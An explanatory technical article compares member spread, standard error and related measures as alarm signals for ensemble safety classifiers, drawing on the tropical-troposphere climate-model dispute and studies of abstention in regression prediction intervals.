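# Predictive spread and standard error as alarm signals for ensemble classifiers

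## What an ensemble's average, spread and standard error measure

An ensemble classifier averages the outputs of several models trained for the same task. The average tends to be steadier than any one model's output, and the disagreement among the models gives a rough idea of how far to trust it. The standard deviation of the outputs measures how far apart the models are. Dividing it by the square root of the number of models gives the standard error, which measures how precisely the average is estimated and shrinks as the ensemble grows. People often confuse the two, but alarms based on them can behave very differently.

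The difference matters for safety classifiers in particular. A safety classifier is a trained model that scores the probability that an input, output or action is unsafe, such as a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or a robot's next movement. A rule called the gate turns this score into a decision at run time, such as allowing the message, blocking it or sending it to a person for review. The gate typically compares some signal with a threshold. An alarm occurs when the signal crosses the threshold, so that the system does not take its default action. An alarm on a safe case is a false alarm, and an unsafe case that passes without an alarm is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the best threshold depends on the consequences of each decision.

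The obvious signal for an ensemble is its average. The remaining questions are whether the gate should also react when the average is low but the models disagree and, if so, which measure of disagreement it should use.

### Five scores and what they estimate

Call the models in the ensemble its members, let M be their number, and write p_m for the probability of "unsafe" that member m gives to one particular input. The averaged score is

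p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M) / M.

If an ensemble's five members give an input A the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the average score is 0.20. Four of the scores are well below that average and one is far above it.

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained independently from different random starting values. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) therefore treats the members as random draws from the distribution of all models that the training procedure could produce. For each input, the average score over infinitely many draws is a fixed number. The average over the ensemble's M members, p̄, estimates that number, and the standard error estimates how far p̄ typically falls from it.

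The member spread is the standard deviation of the scores on one input:

s = √[ sum of (p_m − p̄)² / (M − 1) ].

The spread for A is about 0.34. It estimates how widely scores vary across all the models the procedure could produce, so it approaches a fixed value as M grows.

The standard error is s/√M, about 0.15 for A. It is the typical distance between p̄ and the average of infinitely many members. Unlike s, it approaches zero as the ensemble grows, and quadrupling the number of members roughly halves it.

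A sixth member's score will typically differ from the average of the first five by s√(1 + 1/M), about 0.37 for A. The new score varies around the long-run average with variance s², and the current average varies around it with variance s²/M. These deviations are independent, so their variances add. As M grows, the typical difference approaches s but does not fall below it, because a more precise average does not reduce the variation between individual models.

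Confusing standard deviation with standard error is a common mistake outside machine learning too. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, observes that clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation and basic-science papers mostly report the standard error. Both use their figure as an index of how dispersed the data are, though only the standard deviation reflects dispersion. The tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists the mix-up among the most frequent data-entry errors in such reviews. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three preregistered randomized experiments on how people read scientific findings and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

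### Why a yes-or-no label has no interval

All three measures of spread concern scores, but a gate's designer cares about the label, which is whether this particular input is in fact unsafe. For numerical outcomes, the standard statistical tool for a single case is the prediction interval, a range meant to contain one future outcome with a stated probability. For roughly normal data with a fair number of observations, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations is an adequate 95% interval for the next observation.

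Applied to the members' scores, the same construction gives p̄ ± 2s√(1 + 1/M), which is a forecast of another model's score, not of the label. The label can only be 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). For A, the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.94, although a score cannot be negative. Read as a forecast of the label, it includes 0 and excludes 1, even though one member gave A a score of 0.80. For a second input, B, to which all five members give 0.20, the interval is the single point 0.20, which matches neither label.

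A set of labels replaces the interval. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) defines a prediction set for a yes-or-no label as {0}, {1}, {0, 1} or the empty set. The set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. A confidence interval, by contrast, must contain the probability of the label. The paper illustrates the difference with an extreme case in which every input has a true probability of exactly 0.5. The shortest confidence interval then has width zero, but however much data there is, the prediction set must be {0, 1} for at least a fraction 1 − 2α of inputs, which is 80% of inputs at 90% coverage.

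Less extreme scores lead to the same difficulty. If 20% of the inputs with an averaged score of 0.20 are unsafe, the set {0} contains the right label for 80% of them. To reach 90% coverage within that group, the set has to include both labels for at least half of the group's inputs. A set with both labels always contains the right one, but it only signals to the gate that the label is uncertain. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, concludes more generally that where labels are noisy, covering the label is not a meaningful target, even for someone who knows the whole distribution of the data, and that it is better to estimate the label's probability.

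Barber proves a limit on how well that probability can be estimated. If a procedure's intervals cover the true probability at the stated rate for every possible distribution of the data, they must also cover the label itself at that rate whenever no single input has a positive probability of occurring. Intervals that cover a label have to reach 0 or 1 most of the time, so in noisy problems they are wide, and they do not shrink to nothing however much data the procedure gets. By contrast, a large ensemble's interval p̄ ± 1.96 s/√M is very narrow because it estimates something easier, the average of infinitely many members, which may be some way from the true probability.

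### Splitting the uncertainty of the outcome

Outcome uncertainty is how unsure we are about the single true label given the averaged score, p̄. If we have only p̄, the natural measure of this uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise. It is largest, at 0.25, when p̄ is 0.5, and it is 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1.

A little algebra splits it in two. Imagine picking a member at random and then drawing a label with that member's probability. Averaged over the members, the variance that remains once the member is fixed is

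mean of p_m(1 − p_m) = p̄ − mean of p_m².

The variance of the scores themselves, this time with divisor M in place of M − 1, is

variance of p_m = mean of p_m² − p̄².

Adding the two lines cancels the mean of p_m² and leaves p̄ − p̄², so

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses the law of total variance to derive the same identity for any distribution over the label's probability, not just a finite ensemble.

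For input A the two terms are 0.069 and 0.091, which sum to 0.16, so more than half of the outcome variance comes from disagreement. For input B the terms are 0.16 and 0, because every ensemble member gives the same moderately uncertain score. The total is again 0.16.

The totals are equal because p̄(1 − p̄) depends only on p̄. Outcome uncertainty therefore adds no information to a gate that already uses the averaged score, whereas member spread can distinguish A from B. Between 0 and 0.5, the variance rises with p̄, so a threshold on the variance is equivalent to a threshold on p̄. Above 0.5 it falls, and an input with an averaged score of 0.99 has the same variance, 0.0099, as an input with a score of 0.01. A gate that relies on outcome uncertainty alone would let the 0.99 input through, so it needs a separate rule to block high scores.

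Whether it is useful to tell A and B apart depends on the data and can't be determined by algebra alone. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 20% of the inputs scored 0.2 are unsafe. Gupta and colleagues stress that a model's raw scores generally aren't calibrated unless someone makes them so. Even calibration guarantees little about individual inputs. A classifier that gave every input the same score, equal to the overall share of unsafe inputs, would be perfectly calibrated by their definition. The averaged score can therefore be calibrated even if 30% of inputs like A are unsafe and only 10% of inputs like B are, provided that the two kinds are equally common. In that case the spread helps identify unsafe inputs, and a gate that ignores it loses that information. If 20% of each group is unsafe, an alarm on spread sends A to a reviewer because the models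 disagree, even though A is no more likely than B to be unsafe.

Member spread also depends on the average more than it may seem to. Scores cannot go below zero, so a low average leaves little room for disagreement. The largest possible standard error for a given p̄ occurs when only one member scores above zero, and it equals p̄. An alarm set at 0.10 on the standard error therefore cannot sound for an input whose average score is below 0.10. In a five-member ensemble, an alarm set at the corresponding member spread of 0.22 has the same limit.

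### The same disagreement with a hundred members

Suppose the engineers now enlarge the ensemble from five members to a hundred, and the scores for input A stay in the same proportions. Twenty members give 0.02, twenty give 0.03, and so on up to twenty that give 0.80.

| Quantity | Formula | A, 5 members | A, 100 members | B, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | p̄ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
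| Member spread | s | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Standard error | s/√M | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Spread of one further member around p̄ | s√(1 + 1/M) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Outcome variance | p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The small drop in s, from 0.34 to 0.30, comes entirely from the divisor M − 1, which matters for five scores and hardly at all for a hundred. The members disagree as much as before, since one in five still gives A an 80% probability of being unsafe and the rest still give it 10% or less. But the standard error has fallen by a factor of five. If the gate's alarm threshold is a standard error of 0.10, A triggers the alarm with five members but not with a hundred. With ten members in the same proportions, the standard error is still just above 0.10, but with fifteen it is 0.08, already too low to trigger the alarm. Engineers who enlarge an ensemble to improve accuracy but keep the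 same threshold therefore make the alarm less sensitive to disagreement among the members.

A larger ensemble measures disagreement more reliably, which helps an alarm on spread. If one in five of the models that the training procedure can yield gives A a high score, an ensemble of five contains no such model with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. In those ensembles, the averaged score would be around 0.05, the spread would be tiny, and A would look like an easy case. With a hundred members, the chance of including no such model is negligible. This is a reason to use a larger ensemble, but not a reason to divide the spread by √M.

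### When the two alarms are one alarm

The standard error is as good an alarm signal as the member spread when the ensemble size M is fixed and the threshold is tuned. If M is always five, the standard error s/√M is the spread s divided by 2.24 for every input, so both measures put the inputs in the same order. A threshold of 0.10 on the standard error sets off the alarm on exactly those inputs whose spread exceeds 0.224. An engineer who tunes the threshold on labelled data, for instance to catch 95% of the unsafe cases, gets the same misses and the same false alarms with either measure. The same is true of s√(1 + 1/M), and of a gate that adds a tuned multiple of the spread to the averaged score. An experiment with a fixed ensemble and tuned thresholds therefore cannot show that one of these measures is better than another, because they differ only by a constant factor.

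The two alarms stop being equivalent when M changes. This happens when the ensemble grows and, less obviously, when some members fail to return a score in time, so that M varies from input to input. If only three of five members respond, the standard error is about 30% larger for the same spread, so network traffic makes the gate stricter for that input.

The spread and the standard error also lead to different decisions when the threshold comes from a formula rather than from data. Consider a gate that allows an input if p̄ + 1.96 s/√M is below 0.5, treating this sum as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With five members, A scores 0.495 and narrowly passes. But 1.96 is the multiplier for large samples. The usual multiplier for five draws is 2.78, which gives 0.62 and an alarm, though neither multiplier is trustworthy for scores as lopsided as these. With a hundred members the choice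 of multiplier hardly matters, because the formula gives 0.26 and A passes comfortably. If the designer uses s in place of s/√M, the result is 0.86 with five members and 0.79 with a hundred, an alarm both times. The version with the standard error checks whether the average of infinitely many members is below 0.5, which it very probably is. It doesn't check whether the fifth of the members that disagree with the rest are responding to something real about A.

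The last misreading is to treat the standard error as the probability of a mistake. With a hundred members, A has a standard error of 0.03, but that doesn't mean anything about A has a 3% probability. If the averaged score is calibrated, allowing inputs that score 0.20 is a mistake about 20% of the time, however many members the ensemble has. Member spread isn't an error rate either. B has a spread of zero, but a gate that allows inputs because the members agree still lets unsafe ones through.

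### Mutual information, and the words epistemic and aleatoric

Much of the machine-learning literature measures disagreement with entropy where this account has so far used variance. The entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which runs from 0 bits when the label is certain to 1 bit when p is 0.5. As before, pick a member at random and draw a label with that member's probability. The mutual information between label and member is the average number of bits by which knowing the member reduces the uncertainty about the label:

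I = H(p̄) − mean of H(p_m).

The mutual information is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits for A and zero for B. If each member of A is replaced by twenty with the same prediction, it stays at 0.36 bits. Like member spread, it does not shrink as the ensemble grows in this way, whereas the standard error does. Kirsch uses mutual information as the standard measure of disagreement in deep ensembles, and Sale and colleagues show how closely it parallels the variance of the scores. Both measure how much a prediction would be expected to improve if one learned which probability is right. The variance measures this improvement in squared error, and mutual information measures it in logarithmic loss.

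Variance and mutual information do not always rank inputs alike. If half of the members score one input 0.45 and half score it 0.55, while a second input gets 0.00 from one half and 0.10 from the other, the variance is the same for both inputs, but mutual information is about seven times as large for the second. Sale and colleagues hold that a good measure should not change when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. Of the two, only variance meets this criterion. For a safety classifier, however, mutual information's sensitivity to such shifts might be useful. If most traffic is harmless, most scores will be near zero, where the difference between 0.001 and 0.10 is a hundredfold disagreement about risk, and variance gives it almost no weight.

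The choice between variance and mutual information seems to matter little in practice. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on one set of images and tested how well each measure separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a random familiar one. With pictures of clothing as the familiar set, variance scored 0.882 against handwritten digits and 0.959 against Japanese characters, while mutual information scored 0.895 and 0.969. With small photographs of animals and vehicles as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, variance scored 0.761 and mutual information 0.760. Scores differed much more between the clothing and photograph tests than between the two measures. However, these tests used small, clean image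 collections with ten classes, whereas a safety classifier has two.

The two parts of this uncertainty are called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome, which remains even if the label's probability is known exactly. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a message is a threat, and more training data of the same sort will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right probability, and more data can in principle reduce it. In the variance decomposition, the mean of p_m(1 − p_m) represents the aleatoric part and the variance of the scores represents the epistemic part. In the entropy version, the mean of H(p_m) represents the aleatoric part and the mutual information the epistemic part. A single model with a single score cannot express the epistemic part, because that requires a distribution over possible probabilities. An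 ensemble is a crude version of such a distribution. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026), ensembles are the most common way to represent one in machine learning.

These formulas measure less than their names suggest. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) find it far from obvious how to turn the spread of such a distribution into an amount of ignorance. One of their objections to variance is that it is not largest for the uniform distribution, which makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and which many would take to represent complete ignorance. The uniform distribution has a variance of 0.083, while input A's five scores have a variance of 0.091. By this measure, an ensemble in which four of five members agree closely shows more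 ignorance than one whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The spread can also understate ignorance, because members that share a mistake agree with one another, and their spread is then close to zero on an input that they all get wrong.

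## Climate models against one observed record: a standard error used in place of the spread

Climate researchers also average the output of many models, and in one well-documented dispute the conclusion depended on how they measured the uncertainty of that average. In 2007 David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and S. Fred Singer published *A comparison of tropical temperature trends with model predictions*. They compared the average warming trend of 22 climate models with the observed trend and declared the two inconsistent.

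The trend was in the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which reaches up to about 16 km in the tropics. In climate models, rising greenhouse gases warm this layer faster than the surface. Early satellite and balloon records showed little or no warming there. The authors took their result as evidence that the models were seriously flawed, and Singer later claimed that it falsified the hypothesis of human-caused greenhouse warming.

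### The test of 2007

Douglass and his co-authors used 67 simulations of the twentieth century from their 22 models. Santer, Thorne and colleagues repeated the test for 1979 to 1999 on 49 of those simulations, from 19 models, in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (2008). The test below uses their figures for the lower troposphere.

1. Fit a straight line to each simulated temperature series. If a model has several runs, average their slopes, so that each model contributes one trend.
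2. Average the 19 trends. The result is 0.215 °C per decade, and the standard deviation s between models is 0.092.
3. Divide s by √19 to get the standard error of the average, 0.021.
4. Subtract the observed trend from the models' average and divide by the standard error. If the result is larger than about 2, declare the models inconsistent with observation.

The University of Alabama at Huntsville (UAH) and the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) each produced a temperature record from the same satellite measurements. The UAH trend is 0.060, about seven standard errors below the models' average, and the RSS trend is 0.166, a little over two standard errors below it, so both fail.

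The same gaps look ordinary when measured against the spread between models. The UAH trend is 1.7 standard deviations below the average and the RSS trend is 0.5 below. The test gives a different answer because it divides the standard deviation by √19, and the divisor would have been larger with more models.

### One world, one run

The observed record is also noisy. El Niño and La Niña, the irregular warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, push tropical temperatures up and down from year to year, and a trend over two decades depends partly on when they occur. A climate model produces such swings too, at different times in each run. Santer and colleagues show five runs of one Japanese model that differ only in their starting state. The trends in these runs are 0.042, 0.277, 0.348, 0.362 and 0.371.

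Under the 2007 test, a trend is consistent with the models only if it falls within two standard errors of their average, a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.26. All five runs of the Japanese model fall outside that range, so they would have failed the test of consistency with climate models even though a climate model produced them.

The real climate has run only once, so its trend is one draw from the range of trends that the same climate could have produced. Douglass and his co-authors treated that trend as exact. Santer and colleagues estimated how far it might be off by using the standard error of the fitted slope, here called the trend noise, u. It reflects the ups and downs within a single temperature series and does not depend on the number of models. Because a warm month usually follows a warm month, the estimate has to correct for the correlation r between neighbouring months, which is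 0.884 in the RSS record. The usual correction multiplies the number of months by (1 − r)/(1 + r). The 252 months then carry only as much information as about 16 independent ones, which makes u more than four times as large as a calculation that ignores the correlation would.

### Two hypotheses and their variances

Santer and colleagues separated two questions that the 2007 paper had run together. One is whether an individual model run is consistent with the observed record. This compares one noisy series with another, so it needs the trend noise of both:

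d = (trend of the run − observed trend) / √(u_run² + u_obs²).

Each run is compared with the record separately, so the spread between models is not used. In each of four comparisons (two satellite records, two layers of the atmosphere), at most one of the 49 runs differed significantly from the record at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance alone.

The other question is whether the models' average response matches the underlying trend in the real climate, the part that would remain if El Niño and the rest could be averaged away. This needs the uncertainty of the average and the trend noise of the observed record:

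d₁ = (average of the models − observed trend) / √(s²/M + u_obs²).

The term s²/M is the square of the standard error that Douglass and his co-authors used. It belongs in this formula because the hypothesis concerns an average. Their test omitted the second term. Only the first term shrinks as M grows, so adding models cannot remove the noise in the single observed record.

| Satellite record | Observed trend (°C per decade) | Trend noise u | Statistic of 2007 | Statistic with u added |
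|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAH, lower troposphere | 0.060 | 0.138 | 7.16 | 1.11 |
| RSS, lower troposphere | 0.166 | 0.132 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| UAH, middle troposphere | 0.043 | 0.129 | 6.78 | 1.19 |
| RSS, middle troposphere | 0.142 | 0.129 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

(The published values in the fourth column correspond to division by √18, not √19, which does not affect the argument.) Santer and colleagues list neglecting the noise and using the standard error as separate mistakes. Judging by the numbers, they seem closer to a single mistake. The standard error was wrong because it was used to judge a single outcome, and it does no harm once the formula includes that outcome's own variance.

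### Trying a rule on the ensemble's own members

For anyone designing an alarm, the most useful part of the reply is a check that requires no knowledge of the climate. Santer and colleagues generated artificial temperature series with the length, the variability and roughly the month-to-month correlation of the satellite record, but with no underlying trend. They treated each series in turn as the observation and the rest as models, and applied the test. They repeated this a thousand times for every number of series from 5 to 100. Since all the series came from the same process, a sound test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time.

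The 2007 test rejected 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% with 100. Adding the trend noise kept the rejection rate within one or two percentage points of the nominal rate. The test of individual runs rejected about 6% of the time with the correction for correlated months and more than 60% without it.

A short calculation reproduces the two high figures. Suppose the trends of N individual series vary with standard deviation s. The difference between one trend and the average of the other N − 1 has standard deviation s√(1 + 1/(N − 1)). The 2007 test divides that difference by s/√(N − 1), so the resulting statistic has standard deviation √N, or about 4.4 with 19 series. The usual limit of 1.96 is meant for a statistic with standard deviation 1. Here it is only 0.45 standard deviations from the mean, and a normally distributed quantity falls outside that limit 65% of the time. Adding models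 makes the test worse, because with 100 series the limit shrinks to about 0.2 standard deviations and the rate rises to 84%, and with a thousand the rate would be 95%.

The same check works for a classifier. We can hold out one member, treat its score as an outside observation, and test whether the rule would reject it as inconsistent with the others. In the hundred-member version of input A, twenty members give 0.80 and the other eighty give 0.10 or less. Each member's score is more than three standard errors from the average of the other 99, so a rule based on the standard error would reject every member. Measured by the member spread, the eighty low scores are within one standard deviation of that average and the twenty high scores are about two standard deviations away.

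A rule can pass this check and still be a poor alarm, because the check doesn't use the true label and the held-out member probably shares the others' mistakes.

### What the correction left open

The corrected test has little power to distinguish good models from bad ones, so passing it is weak evidence for the models. McIntyre and McKitrick (2009), in *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends*, point out that the larger trend noise also enters the comparison between the observed trend and zero. On the data to 1999, none of the four observed trends differs significantly from zero.

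Santer and colleagues' sharper test gave mixed results. Subtracting the troposphere's temperature from the surface's removes much of their shared El Niño noise and reduces the trend noise from about 0.13 to less than 0.04. With the RSS record, the models' average agreed with observation for all four surface datasets. With the UAH record, the average disagreed for all four, and between 31% and 88% of the individual runs also failed the test, depending on the surface dataset. The researchers argue that the RSS record fits better with other datasets and with the physics of moist air, but concede that they cannot say for certain which satellite record is right.

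McIntyre and McKitrick then applied the corrected test of the average to newer data. They accepted that the observed trend is a random quantity with correlated errors, but objected that the comparison stopped in 1999, when most of the model runs ended, although satellite data were available for years afterwards. They extended the observations to the end of 2008 and assumed that the models' trends would have continued at the same rate, an assumption described as reasonable in Santer's supplementary material. With the UAH record, the difference between the modelled and observed trends was now significant in both layers, from 2003 onwards in the middle troposphere and only in 2008 in the lower. With the RSS record, the difference was approaching significance in the middle troposphere but was not close to it in the lower.

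Uncertainty can legitimately shrink this way. A longer record averages out more El Niños, which normally reduces u_obs, whereas adding models does not. With a smaller u_obs, the same gap between models and observation is more significant. Still, the result for the lower troposphere rests on crossing the threshold in a single year, and Santer and colleagues had warned that their correction for correlated months tends to be too small, which makes the test reject too readily.

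The finding also concerns only the average, and an average of imperfect models can be measurably wrong while several of them agree with the record. McIntyre and McKitrick also wanted to repeat the test of individual runs on the newer data, but they report that Santer declined to send them the processed model series and referred them to the public archive.

The correction removed an invalid argument against the models but did not show that they were right. The two satellite records still disagreed, and Christy (2010) and several co-authors, including Douglass, published a further assessment with tropical data up to 2009.

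### Experts who see only the uncertainty of an average

Zhang and colleagues tested medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty, and these experts made a mistake similar to the one in the 2007 test. The 2007 error therefore need not have come from carelessness or motive. Everyone saw the same scientific findings, but the researchers randomly varied whether the chart showed only the uncertainty of the averages, only the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Participants then answered questions about the size and importance of the findings.

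Charts that showed only the uncertainty of the averages, the usual practice, could lead even these experts to overestimate treatment effects significantly. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar result from two earlier experiments. Participants who saw 95% confidence intervals thought a treatment was more effective and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw 95% prediction intervals.

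Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome in a trial by 0.2 standard deviations. With 5,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.16 to 0.24 standard deviations, and a chart of the two averages shows a clear separation. But a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one only about 56% of the time, and that figure would be the same with five million people. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, makes the related point that intuitions about averages and individual outcomes formed in familiar settings fail when samples are much larger.

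Zhang and colleagues tested the simple remedy of showing participants both kinds of uncertainty. Participants who saw both judged the effects more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings stayed about the same on average. The experiments used charts of research findings, so they do not establish how a reviewer would read a classifier's averaged score with an error bar.

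## Numerical predictions: interval width and member disagreement as reasons to abstain

The corrected climate test added the noise of a single observed record to the uncertainty of an average. When a neural network predicts a number, such as a price or a patient's age, the interval around its prediction combines the same two quantities. If the interval is too wide, the system can abstain, withholding its answer and leaving the case to a person. It can also abstain when the members of an ensemble disagree. Interval width and member disagreement are separate signals for numerical predictions, and researchers have compared them directly.

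### Two intervals from one ensemble

Heskes (1996), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, assumes that each observed target is an underlying mean, which depends on the input, plus random noise. His confidence interval is for the mean and his prediction interval is for one new target, so the second also has to allow for the noise and is wider. He constructs both from one ensemble:

1. Draw a resampled copy of the training data by picking points at random with replacement, as many as the original has. About 37% of the original points are missing from any one copy.
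2. Train a network on the copy, and stop when its error on the missing points starts to rise.
3. Repeat this for 20 to 50 copies and average the networks' outputs.
4. Compute the member spread s at the input. The confidence interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of s.
5. Estimate the noise variance σ². For each training point, average only the networks that did not train on it, square the distance to the target and subtract s². Then fit a smooth function of the input to the results.
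6. Add the two variances. The prediction interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of √(s² + σ²).

Step 5 uses the points a network wasn't trained on because the network fits its training points too closely, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

Heskes tested the method with 25 networks on 50 points from a known curve. The intervals were meant to contain 68% of new targets and contained 65% of 1,000 test points. A simpler procedure, which measured noise on the training points and ignored s, reached only 58%. He attributes most of that difference to the noise estimate. Including s mattered mainly in the middle of the range and beyond its ends, where data were scarce and his intervals widened. He tested only one synthetic problem, and both procedures' noise estimates were far from the true noise level. The 65% may therefore be close to 68% partly because intervals that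 were too wide in some places offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

### Two meanings of "standard error"

Heskes is right not to divide s by √M in step 4. Each resampled copy stands in for a new dataset the researchers might have collected, so the networks' outputs vary roughly as a single network's output would if someone gathered new data and trained again. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, uses the standard deviation of the resampled predictions to estimate the prediction's standard error, which here means the sampling error of one trained network.

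Dividing by √M gives the standard error as defined earlier, which here covers only the error from training finitely many networks on copies of the same 50 points. Training more networks reduces that error, but not the error from having only 50 points. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) calls the first kind of error Monte Carlo noise and the second sampling noise, and warns that careless estimates of sampling noise can include Monte Carlo noise and be far too large.

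Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the member spread is 1 and there are 25 networks. If all errors are normal and unbiased, the 95% bands are as follows.

| What the band should contain | Half-width | 25 networks | 100 networks | New outcomes inside, 25 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of infinitely many such networks | 1.96 s/√M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10% |
| The underlying mean | 1.96 s | 2.0 | 2.0 | 46% |
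| One new outcome | 1.96 √(s² + σ²) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 95% |

The middle band is the easiest to mistake for a prediction interval. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes an interval built this way from the members' outputs alone, and notes that the variance of those outputs reflects epistemic uncertainty more than noise.

The argument changes for a deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of such an ensemble's average as

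σ²_data + σ²_training / M.

The first term is the error from having one finite dataset, which every member shares. The second comes from the randomness of training. The member spread estimates only σ_training, so dividing it by √M accounts for the second term but omits the first. To estimate the first term, the researchers save each network late in training, repeat the last 30% of training on targets simulated from the network's own predictions, and measure how far its output moves.

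On data simulated from Boston house prices, they estimated a data variance of 0.91 and a training variance of 1.52. With five members, the true standard error of the average is 1.10, while s/√5 is 0.55. The undivided spread s, 1.23, happens to be closer. With a hundred members, the true standard error is still 0.96, but s/√M falls to 0.12.

Sluijterman and his co-authors also checked how often 80% confidence intervals contained the true mean at each input, on eight simulated datasets. Their method came closer to 80% than a plain deep ensemble on seven of them, even though they gave the plain ensemble the undivided spread. Heskes's kind of resampling did worse than the plain ensemble on all eight. However, the experiments used ensembles of five, and Heskes recommends 20 to 50 copies.

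### A √5 that appears only in the code

The two formulas are easy to mix up. In *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) train networks to output the lower and upper ends of an interval directly. Training rewards narrow intervals and penalises the network if they contain fewer than 95% of the targets. A single network accounts only for the noise, so they train five and average their bounds. According to the paper, they then move each averaged bound outwards by 1.96 times the spread of the members' values for that bound. In *Prediction Intervals*, Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020) report that the code also divides this spread by √M, which makes the intervals narrower. They find no theoretical justification for either version. If each network's interval already had the right coverage, both versions would produce intervals that contain too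 many targets.

For numerical predictions, dividing by √M can change the order of the inputs even when the ensemble size is fixed, because the formula adds the spread to the width of the averaged interval. Suppose one input has an averaged interval 6.0 wide and a member spread of 0.2 at each end, and another has a width of 5.0 and a spread of 0.5. The printed formula gives total widths of 6.8 and 7.0, so the second input triggers a width alarm before the first. The formula in the code gives 6.4 and 5.9, which reverses the order.

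### Disagreement against interval width

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, compared a wide interval, disagreement among members and a low value from a trained gate as reasons to abstain. They started from the network in *PIVEN* (Simhayev, Katz and Rokach, 2020), which outputs two bounds and a point estimate between them. The gate is an additional output between 0 and 1, and the system abstains when it falls below a threshold. During training, the gate's value weights each example's loss, and a penalty applies if the average value drops below a chosen acceptance rate. The network can therefore reduce its loss by assigning low values to examples it predicts badly, but the penalty limits how many. The full method has two gates, one for intervals that miss the true value and one for poor point estimates, but the comparison with ensembles uses a single-gate version.

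The ensemble has five interval networks. Rubi and Katz measured disagreement both as the variance of the members' point estimates and as the spread of their bounds. They calculated the ensemble's own width using the formula divided by √M. Of the 20 datasets, 18 are tables with between 308 and about 580,000 rows. The other two are image collections, one of hand X-rays for estimating bone age and one of celebrity photographs for estimating age.

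For each signal, they accepted between 30% and 100% of the inputs, starting with those that looked safest, and averaged the root-mean-square error of the accepted predictions over that range. They rescaled the result so that 0 matches abstaining on the same model's widest intervals and 1 matches an ideal ranking of the inputs by their actual errors. A negative value means the signal did worse than interval width. They repeated this with an interval score, which is the interval's width plus, when the true value falls outside the interval, 40 times its distance from the nearest endpoint.

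| Reason to abstain | Prediction error, median | Better than width | Interval score, median | Better than width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of point estimates | −0.34 | 2 of 20 | −0.62 | 6 of 19 |
| Disagreement of bounds | −0.37 | 2 of 20 | −0.55 | 5 of 19 |
| Trained gate | 0.65 | 20 of 20 | 0.87 | 20 of 20 |

The medians are for the tabular datasets. Member disagreement did worse than the ensemble's own interval width for prediction error on 18 of the 20 datasets. Every ensemble had five members, so an alarm based on the standard error would have done worse just as often.

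Disagreement likely did worse than width for two reasons. First, disagreement reflects uncertainty about the mean, while the error of a prediction also includes noise. In the example with a noise of 3 and a spread of 1, noise accounts for nine tenths of the expected squared error. Second, the point estimate always lies inside the interval, so the error cannot exceed the width when the interval contains the target.

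Width loses that advantage when used to predict whether the interval missed. Its area under the curve was 0.38, which is worse than guessing, because wide intervals miss less often than narrow ones. Disagreement reached about 0.59 and the trained gate 0.79. Disagreement still did worse than width on most datasets under the interval score, probably because that score also penalizes width.

Rubi and Katz also report that disagreement fell further behind width on datasets where the noise varies more from input to input, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The direction is plausible, but part of the correlation follows from how they measure this variation. They use how well interval width tracks the actual error, which is close to measuring how well width works as a signal.

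The authors are also testing their own method, the gated network. The table doesn't directly compare the gate's errors with the ensemble's, because they belong to different models and each is scored against its own model's width and ideal ranking. Against a separately trained interval network with a width threshold, the gated network won 16 comparisons and lost three. It needs a new model for every acceptance rate, and ten rates take about 16 times as much training as one ordinary interval network. The ensemble uses the same five networks for every rate but has to run all five on every input. The finding that width beat disagreement doesn't involve the new method, so the authors' interest in the outcome is less likely to have biased it.

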